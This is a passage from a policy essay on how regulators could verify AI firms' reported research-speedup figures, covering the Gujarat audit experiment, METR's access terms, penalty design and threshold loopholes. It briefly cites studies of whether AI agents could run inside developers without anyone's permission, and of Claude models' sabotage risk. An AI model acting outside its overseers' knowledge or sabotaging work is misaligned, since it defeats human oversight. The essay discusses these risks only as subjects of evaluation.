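- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched the repeat checks.

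Near the end of the experiment, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of factories under the old system. In that sample, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these were just below the limit, presumably because passing narrowly attracts less attention than passing easily. A speedup trigger would produce the same kind of bunching, which in this case the auditors created on the factories' behalf.

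Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, which would leave a false-pass rate of about 6%. Their readings also rose by 50% to 70% of the earlier gap between reported and repeated readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each one's reports across the two systems. So the improvement didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

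About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that factories under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

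The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to a few AI firms

Duflo and colleagues suggest that random assignment worked partly because a factory could no longer dismiss its auditor to get a better report. Even if a country had only one qualified evaluator, a regulator could appoint it and the firm would be unable to replace it with a friendlier one. But with only two or three evaluators, the regulator loses the unpredictability of random assignment. Every firm will know all the evaluators, and their staff may hope to work for the firms one day.

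Payment from a central pool is easy to copy and would cost little. METR's October assessment took about 11 weeks. If five developers each needed one assessment a year, and a second team repeated each one, the work would take 110 team-weeks, or a little over two teams working all year. At an assumed $3 million a year for a team of six, each developer would pay roughly $1.3 million a year. In the earlier worked example, crossing the trigger cost a firm $500 million. Finding two teams who know how to do the work would be much harder than paying them.

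The 20% rate of repeat checks would be too low. With five reports a year, a regulator would repeat one measurement a year on average, and any given firm would have about an even chance of going three years without a repeat. With so few reports, it makes more sense to repeat every measurement.

Paying for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy. There, the repeat check measured the same pollutants at the same places, so it gave a good idea of the right answer. Nobody can observe the true speedup multiple, so two evaluators estimating it are both guessing. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, each would be tempted to report the number it expected from the other, most likely the figure the firm has already published. A regulator could instead reward accuracy on details that can be checked, such as whether the list of models is complete and whether the dates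 match the logs.

### METR's terms

So far, METR has done most of the outside checking that bears on speedups. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, ETV Bharat reports, so its funding is closer to Gujarat's central pool than to a factory paying its own auditor. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use), according to METR's *Featured Research* page.

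Its rights to see records and publish findings have varied a lot within a single year.

| Work | What METR could see | Control over publication | Speedup figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | The strongest internal models of four developers and non-public information about their use | Each firm could redact its own non-public information or leave silently, but none could block the report | No, though the information included trends in the pace of progress |
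| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The private risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | No |
| Speedup assessment and review of the automated R&D section, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Systems much like those that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No veto, and only narrowly defined redactions | Possible, but the announced terms don't promise one |

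METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. This shows that developers will sometimes hand over what an independent measurement needs, at least when a bad result has no legal consequence.

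Participants could drop out at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not have announced their withdrawal. That would be a serious flaw in a speedup rule. If a report covers three of four firms, readers should know whether the fourth declined to take part or left after seeing its number.

The November speedup assessment gave METR more data but less freedom to publish it. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but it didn't have to, so a less candid evaluator could have kept quiet. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

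### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that a METR team had started. OpenAI's version was still a promise then, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

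Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Customer data, legally privileged information (mostly communications with lawyers) and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic insists on a redaction, METR may dispute it publicly without revealing what was removed.

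Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms look like a real concession by Anthropic. They are also more generous than the company's terms for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is developing a middle tier that will let evaluators publish without approval but give them less access than METR has.

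It isn't clear whether the new terms would have made the November assessment easier to check. That assessment was a separate project that began before the embedded team's work. Most of what Anthropic removed from it concerned the causes of the speedup, and the company could argue that some of this touches on model architecture. It would have to make that argument knowing that METR could publicly disagree.

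Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but checking one number is a much smaller job. A team doing only that could ignore most of the documents that Krell expects to overwhelm it.

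The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them.

### The White House accord and state rules

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory could keep its promise by having auditors check its security controls but not its research speed.

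State audit rules, such as Illinois's SB 315, would help check a speedup figure only if they required the auditor to recompute it. An auditor who checks only whether a firm followed its own published framework has to pass a firm that chose a lenient baseline, as long as the framework allowed it. A regulator can use a registry of auditors, like California's, to find out who offers audits, but a general registration is unlikely to test whether an auditor can measure the pace of AI research, which is a rarer skill.

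### Trade secrets

Anthropic's main argument for redacting METR's assessment was that an account of what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. This argument for secrecy is stronger here than in most audits, because the best evidence that AI has sped up research is a description of exactly how it did so. A chemical factory, by contrast, can reveal how much it pollutes without revealing how it makes its dye.

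Anthropic's earlier redactions show the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument that two Claude models were unlikely to sabotage anything. Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions on four points:

- how much they covered
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
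- whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small and reasonable, and the public version marked where each one was. A year later, Anthropic made far heavier redactions when the subject was research speedup.

Outside evaluators can also leak data. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get at internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that held the research records of every leading developer would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

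An evaluator could examine the records without removing them from the firm's systems. METR's embedded staff already work on Anthropic's hardware. The evaluator could take away only a short list of results, such as the multiple, its range and the number under each alternative method. None of these would help a rival much.

Another option is to give the full version to a government body in confidence. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Developers could submit a speedup multiple and its supporting figures the same way. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, which might work once but would be a poor way to collect a number every year.

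If a firm shares its evidence confidentially, the public has to rely on officials instead of the company, and officials may lack the staff to understand what they receive. The government body could reduce that problem by announcing whether the firm's public figure matched its private one. A second evaluator would also help, because when outsiders can't see the evidence, the next best thing is for two separate teams to see it and reach the same conclusion.

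### Dependence on the firms' goodwill

An evaluator that takes no money from a firm can still depend on it. METR admits in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected its choices. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it pushed back only on redactions that it thought mattered a great deal. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

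Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but the operational part is harder to meet because METR can't assess unreleased models or internal data unless a developer gives it access.

Research on credit ratings gives a reason to worry. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

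METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR more access in October. In November, METR reported publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. But nobody else can see the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make, and a firm that expected a damaging result might never have invited METR.

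In the Gujarat study, the same people reported differently under different rules, which suggests changing the terms evaluators work under instead of looking for more honest evaluators. If the law gave a regulator's chosen evaluator a right of access, an evaluator that annoyed a firm could still come back the next year. The pool that paid the evaluator could also buy its computing power, so the evaluator wouldn't need free tokens from the firm.

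### Firms that write less down

If a firm has to share whatever it records, it may record less. A researcher who would once have written "we're probably past 2 already" in an internal document might say it aloud instead. The firm could also stop running its own estimates, or have its lawyers commission them. Even METR's embedded team has no access to legally privileged information, so evaluators might never see an estimate commissioned by lawyers.

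A regulation can avoid much of this by relying on records that a firm can't do without. The firm has to log its training runs, pay its staff and score its models, and an outsider can calculate a pace multiple from the scores and dates alone. With a missing-data rule like the one in the model registration, the firm would gain nothing by keeping poor records. The regulation could also state that facts such as scores and dates don't become secret because a lawyer asked for them.

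Candid opinions, like Anthropic's private admission that it might have passed 2, are harder to preserve. Staff would have less reason to withhold them if the penalty depended on the number outsiders recomputed and staff comments were used only as leads for further checks.

Evaluators can also ask the firm direct questions. For its 2025 review, METR had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. For a speedup figure, one item might be "We have listed every model that beat our previous best since January." A firm that shades its figure by omission would then have to give a false answer, which is a much bigger step than staying quiet. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but a regulator would only need to keep them on file.

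### Employees who report a discrepancy

METR also asked Anthropic in 2025 whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. This is a weak check because whistleblowers may not have told the company.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

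Someone who knows that the firm's private estimate was 2.1 and its published one 1.8 might not qualify for whistleblower protection, which may not cover jobs such as maintaining benchmark scores. The shaded figure may also be legal. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a firm that used a defensible method would probably claim that exception. A speedup rule could close both gaps by requiring the firm to file its internal estimates with the published one, and by protecting anyone, including contractors, who tells the regulator or the evaluator that an estimate is missing.

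Private interviews would make this easier, since an employee could mention a problem without filing a complaint. In October, METR proposed that all developers allow them. The evaluator should choose whom to interview. Suppose 100 people do work relevant to the speedup and five of them know of a higher internal estimate. If the evaluator picks 15 people at random, it has about a 56% chance of interviewing at least one of the five, whereas the firm could pick 15 who don't know about the estimate.

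None of this helps when the whole team believes its low number, because then no employee has anything to report. An outsider who recomputes the figure from the logs can still find the mistake.

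## Setting consequences so that a low report gains less

Outside checks make shading easier to catch. Rule writers can also reduce what a firm gains from shading by changing how large the consequence is, when it starts, and what happens when the evidence is unclear or missing.

### One line or five steps

In the earlier worked example, a firm pays $500 million if it reports 2.0 and nothing if it reports 1.99. If the regulator instead splits that cost into five steps of $100 million, at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, hiding one step saves $100 million. That equals the expected penalty, so no firm gains by hiding just one step.

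But a firm can hide several steps at once, and that pays if the penalty stays the same however many it hides. Using the same cost of shading as before, the best choices are:

| True multiple | One line at 2 | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Reports honestly | Reports just under 1.6, gains $84m |
| 2.0 | Reports just under 2, gains $400m | Reports just under 1.6, gains $136m |
| 2.2 | Reports just under 2, gains $384m | Reports just under 1.6, gains $156m |
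| 2.5 | Reports just under 2, gains $300m | Reports just under 1.8, gains $104m |
| 2.8 | Reports just under 2, gains $144m | Reports honestly |

The steps cut the gain by more than half in most rows. But they also give the firm at 1.8 a new reason to shade, and some reports end up further from the truth. Both problems go away if the penalty grows with the gap between the true and reported speedup. At an expected $100 million for each hidden step, no firm gains by hiding any number of steps. With a single line, the expected penalty had to be $500 million.

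A consequence could also rise smoothly with the reported speedup, say by $50 million for every 0.1 between 1.5 and 2.5. Then there is no threshold to report just below, and even with the flat $100 million penalty, no firm gains more than about $56 million by shading its report. This works for consequences that can be applied in small amounts, such as days of auditing, but not for all-or-nothing ones, such as halting a training run.

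More thresholds also mean more disputes. A firm whose measurement moves by 0.15 between reports will keep crossing the same threshold in both directions, so the rule has to specify when a firm moves back down. But false alarms matter less, because crossing one threshold by mistake costs $100 million instead of $500 million.

### A cheap first step

The first step could be an audit or more frequent reporting. Suppose this step costs the firm $5 million. If a firm were certain to pay a $1 million penalty for shading its report, only firms with true multiples between 1.6 and 1.7 would still have a reason to shade. Fines on the scale of those in current AI law can therefore limit shading when the step is cheap.

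The European Union's AI Act starts this way. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, or of learning that it will. Anthropic took a similar approach in October 2024, when it turned an early threshold for autonomous AI into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer bring in stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic also writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds with lighter requirements below its research-automation threshold, but the July 2026 version contains none.

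An audit is cheap for a firm only if the firm isn't afraid of what the auditor will find. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the auditor's own measurement will trigger the $500 million consequence. The expected cost of the audit is then about $205 million, and the firm will shade its report to avoid it. A regulator can prevent this by auditing every large developer every year, whatever it reports, and using the multiple only to set how thorough the audit is. This burdens firms that are far from the threshold, but by the earlier estimate an assessment costs each developer about $1.3 million a year.

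### Who has to prove what

A rule can require the firm to show that it is below the line by applying the trigger to the upper end of the firm's range instead of its best estimate. This catches nearly every real crossing but also causes many false alarms. The table assumes measurements as uncertain as METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic.

| True multiple | Chance of triggering if the best estimate must reach 2 | Chance if the upper end must reach 2 |
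|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Under 0.1% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 73% |
| 1.8 | 25% | 96% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 99% |

A firm under the second rule has a reason to measure well. If it halves its uncertainty, the chance of a false alarm at a true multiple of 1.5 falls from 73% to about 12%. If the rule instead required the whole range to be above 2, the firm would gain from measuring badly, and a firm with poor enough records would never cross the threshold.

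Anthropic has carried this burden. From October 2024 its policy required an affirmative case that its models were far enough from its thresholds. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the company's rewritten policy, says that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He calls the situation in which neither case is convincing a "grey zone", and expects Anthropic to stay in it for a long time.

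When it is unclear whether a firm has crossed a threshold, the firm can tolerate a filter on dangerous questions, but a halt to training could last for years without anyone showing that it was necessary. Whether the firm has proved that it hasn't crossed the threshold can also become a matter of opinion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the firm for minor steps, and to require stronger evidence of a crossing before a disruptive one.

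### When there is no number

A rule that treats a missing number as a crossing must specify which step was crossed. Under the five steps, a firm with a speedup of 2.4 owes $500 million. If a missing number counts as crossing only the first step, that firm can save $400 million by not reporting, without making a false statement. If it counts as crossing all five, a firm with a speedup of 1.3 could owe $500 million because a corrupted log file left it without a number to report.

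A regulator could apply the first step at once and add another for each further month without a number, so a firm that kept withholding it would reach the top step after four more months. The regulator would stop adding steps once an outsider had estimated the number from whatever records survive. This would still be harsh on some honest firms, particularly young companies with no earlier models to use as a baseline. For them, the regulator could use the industry's past pace instead.

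A gap in reporting is harder to penalise when nobody outside the firm can see it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators can't independently tell which systems exist when companies use them only internally, because outsiders have nothing to observe. Companies can also keep retraining an internal system without releasing a distinct new version. A firm could then truthfully report that it had no new models to score. Regulators could instead require a score every three months for whichever system the firm's researchers use most, though this would mean four rounds of testing a year.

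### Several indicators at once

Training-compute rules suggest a way to combine measures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate triggers for a model's development cost and its compute use, either of which would bring the model under the rules. With only one trigger, a developer could stay below it by shifting between spending and compute, since human-written examples cost a lot but need no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. Each trigger is also a backup if the other is measured wrongly. For instance, a developer that buys services from another company may not know how much compute they used, but it has the invoice.

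A speedup rule could combine the pace multiple, task uplift and the share of research that AI leads. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing, and their errors are independent.

| Trigger | False alarms | Real crossings caught | Indicators the firm must shade if all three are over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 97% | Three |
| Any two | 0.7% | 78% | Two |
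| All three | 0.01% | 34% | One |

In practice the errors would overlap, because all three depend on the same staff and records, so combining them would help less than this. Letting any one of them trigger the consequence suits an audit, and requiring two suits something more burdensome. Requiring all three mostly lets the firm choose which one to shade to avoid the consequence. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration has this weakness, since all of its conditions must hold.

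Extra indicators require more measurement and make the result harder to explain. A firm with readings of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3 can truthfully tell the public that most of its indicators are below 2.

### Loopholes in training-compute thresholds

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count all the compute and money a project uses, including abandoned training runs. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. By their account, that figure left out the cost of training a stronger DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would leave out discarded branches of development.

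A speedup multiple based on the same principle would include unsuccessful research and work done by partners. Casper and colleagues count several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would stop a firm from excluding its AI-run experiments by moving them to an affiliate.

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to get a more capable model while staying under the compute thresholds in the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

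| Technique | How it gets under the threshold | Proposed fix | Equivalent for a speedup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model | The extra training may not count | Count it once it passes 15% of the original compute | Many small changes of method |
| Model reuse, or training a model with the help of an older one | Saves up to about 10 times the compute | Adjust for the saving, and cover any model whose "teacher" is over the line | An unreleased model does the research, but only released models count |
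| Model expansion, or enlarging a trained model | Saves 20% to 76% of the compute | Adjust for the saving | Calling a new model an update |
| Inference, or using more compute when the model answers | Moves compute from training to use | Count inference too | Giving AI more work outside the sampled tasks |

The 15% figure comes from data on how models improve with size. About 14.4% more compute produces the smallest improvement that stands out from noise. Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to pursue anything smaller, because Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But they would add up a developer's separate rounds of fine-tuning. A speedup rule could likewise add up a firm's changes of method. A single change that lowers the reported multiple by 0.05 isn't worth an investigation, but four of them lower it from 2.1 to 1.9.

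Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. The exemption has some appeal for a speedup rule, particularly if a firm that crosses the threshold must move staff into safety research, as IFP proposes. Without it, the required research would count toward the speedup and keep the firm over the threshold. But firms could label other work as safety research, since much safety work also makes models more useful. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report with a justification for each exemption that an auditor can check. This adds paperwork, but it makes the firm defend each exemption separately.

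### Thresholds that the firm can rewrite

Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise thresholds and accounting standards as often as every three or six months, because AI changes quickly. It matters who does the revising. Anthropic logs each change to its own policy, and the threshold for research automation has moved several times:

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
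| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically accelerates scaling |
| February 2026 | One level: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling that a slowdown elsewhere cancels out no longer counts |

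Each 2026 change made the threshold harder to cross or ruled out a reading that would have made it easier to cross. Anthropic's remark about subjective assessments was about the entry-level threshold, which it judged Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed. The February change was awkwardly timed because it removed that threshold from the policy only two weeks later. GovAI notes that the company had promised to make an affirmative case about its safeguards at that level and no longer promises to do so.

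Karnofsky led the rewrite and says he had pushed for it for about a year, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company also declared in November that it had met the revised threshold, which it would have been unlikely to do if the revisions were only meant to avoid that. But in February, an outsider had no way to rule out that motive.

The same rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, mainly because of competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Karnofsky adds that the next level of safeguards would have required protecting models from state-backed hackers, possibly within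 two years, and that he saw no plausible way to do that without a pause or something close to one.

Critics replied that a pledge is worthless if the company can delete it when it becomes burdensome. One LessWrong comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Another says that people made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had always expected the policy to change a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of whether anyone can trust the company's commitments.

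GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first, then came to prefer it to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep. The pledge had always had an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in its second version to cover cases where competitors were about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The analysts still thought the change gave up a credible signal of danger, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction as a pause.

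If a law refers to "the threshold in the developer's framework", the firm can change the law's effect by editing its framework. The law could instead specify the version in force on a given date, or require the firm to report against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any change. Anthropic's public changelog and marked-up versions would make changes to its thresholds easy to check.

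### Fines for false statements

New York's fines are similar in size to California's $1 million per violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the maximum was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also said the state's attorney general can sue over false statements, among other things.

Both laws make it easier to penalise a firm for falsifying a number than for shading it. In California, a firm that only picked a favourable baseline could invoke SB 53's good-faith exception, though that defence would be weaker if an email showed the firm had calculated four speedup multiples and published the lowest.

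SB 53 separately forbids large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they followed their own published frameworks. If a framework names the baseline, the window and the models that count, a firm that quietly switches baselines and still claims to have followed the framework is making a false statement. Specifying the method in the framework therefore makes some shading punishable, even though SB 53 doesn't refer to speedups.

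A fine deters a firm from reporting a low number only if someone can detect it. Kwon and Casper write that both state laws require summaries of risk assessments, not the evaluation data behind them, and that neither law includes independent verification. If the chance of detection is 10%, deterring a firm that saves $500 million by reporting low takes a fine of $5 billion.

The EU's AI Act comes closer. Article 101 allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying the Commission with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. For a company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum is $1.2 billion. A firm that left out its other three multiples could be fined for giving incomplete information, provided the Commission had asked for them.

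If an outsider recomputes the speedup multiple and finds it above the threshold, a regulator can also treat the firm as having crossed it on the date of the original report, without proving that the firm misreported on purpose.

### Severe consequences and honest numbers

Karnofsky felt pressure to declare Anthropic's models below the line. This points to the most serious objection to any severe trigger, which is that the pressure to report a low number is strongest when a halt would matter most. In the bank study, risk figures were also least reliable during the crisis. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest once its reports could no longer trigger a halt.

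Later events partly support him. Anthropic was candid about the speedup in its private August report and in its November decision. But by METR's account, the public August report understated the speedup, even though no pause depended on it. The evidence covers one company over nine months, with a share sale under way, so it can't settle the matter.

The reply is that a trigger without a consequence changes nothing, and Karnofsky's own evidence supports this. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. He thinks this worked because the target was ambitious but achievable and everyone knew the leadership had publicly committed to it. But the next level of security looked out of reach, so staff could only try long shots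 or hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

This suggests setting consequences that a firm can prepare for. For example, "halt training" could become "halt training unless you log all AI research work and an outsider has tested your security". Suppose preparation cuts the cost of crossing the threshold from $500 million to $150 million. With the same $100 million expected penalty, the highest multiple worth hiding falls from 3 to about 2.35. A discount for firms that promptly report their own crossing would also help. If it halved the original $500 million cost, the highest multiple worth hiding would fall to about 2.6, but the discount would also weaken the restraint on firms that do cross.

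Some dangers may be too serious to handle with a consequence that a firm can comfortably prepare for. Karnofsky himself doesn't think voluntary policies can keep the risk low. If the right response is a halt, the firm's own figure is a poor basis for it, and the regulator needs a measurement that the firm doesn't control.

A halt that applies only to the firm that reports honestly also rewards its less candid rivals. IFP's criteria for good policy include not systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A regulator could respond to the first reported crossing by having outsiders measure every large developer within, say, 60 days. The honest firm would still face the consequences of crossing, but a rival that had shaded its number would no longer gain a lead by keeping quiet.
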